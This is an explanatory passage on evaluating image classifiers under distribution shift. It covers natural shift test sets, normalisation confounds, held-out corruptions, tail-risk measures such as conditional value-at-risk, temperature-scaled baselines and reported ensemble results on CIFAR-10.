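A claim about reliability under shift should name the shift and include a test on a natural example of it. CIFAR-10 classifiers can be tested on CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10 and STL-10 with almost no extra computation once the networks are trained. A result on CIFAR-10-C alone supports a claim about synthetic noise, blur, weather and digital corruption.

The training recipe needs as much detail as the averaging method, including the pretraining data, every augmentation and the type of normalisation, and the baseline needs the same recipe. Normalisation is easy to overlook. On Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, Seligmann and colleagues found that computing batch-normalisation statistics from the test batch, instead of using stored training values, removed the whole performance gap between familiar and shifted images. A method that seemed to close that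 gap might have done so only by changing the normalisation.

A model trained with augmentation beyond crops and flips must also be tested on a second set of corruptions that differ from the benchmark's main ones. Mintun and colleagues recommend using some corruption types for development and holding others back for the final test. The benchmark's validation types are too similar to the main ones for this purpose. Speckle noise, for instance, is close to the three main noise types.

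An average can also hide rare, severe errors. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* that a low mean error is not enough in medicine or driving. They use the conditional value-at-risk, which is the mean of the worst losses, for example the largest 10%.

Suppose one model assigns the true class a probability of 0.9 on nine images and 0.001 on the tenth, while another assigns it 0.45 on all ten. Their mean log losses are almost equal, at 0.79 and 0.80. The mean loss on the worst tenth of images is 6.9 for the first model and 0.80 for the second. The same calculation over the corruption types in CIFAR-10-C would show whether a model with a good average fails badly on noise or pixelation.

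Minimising tail loss is a different goal from calibration, so a report has to specify which one is intended. In an example from Löhr and colleagues, the true probabilities of two outcomes are 0.8 and 0.2. With log loss and a loss threshold of 0.5, the risk-averse prediction is about 0.61 and 0.39, which is by design less confident than the true probabilities.

A report on confidence should include at least signed ECE and NLL at each severity, for every method, before and after temperature scaling fitted on clean images. Without the scaled baseline, part of the advantage of model averaging may be a correction that a single temperature could have made.

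Seligmann and colleagues found that, for a 20-layer ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a deep ensemble raised accuracy at severity 5 from 68.9% to 73.3% and cut calibration error from 0.217 to 0.075. Their results support extending the accuracy gain to three natural shifts in images, but not to fine-tuned text classifiers, where the ensemble was no more accurate than one network.
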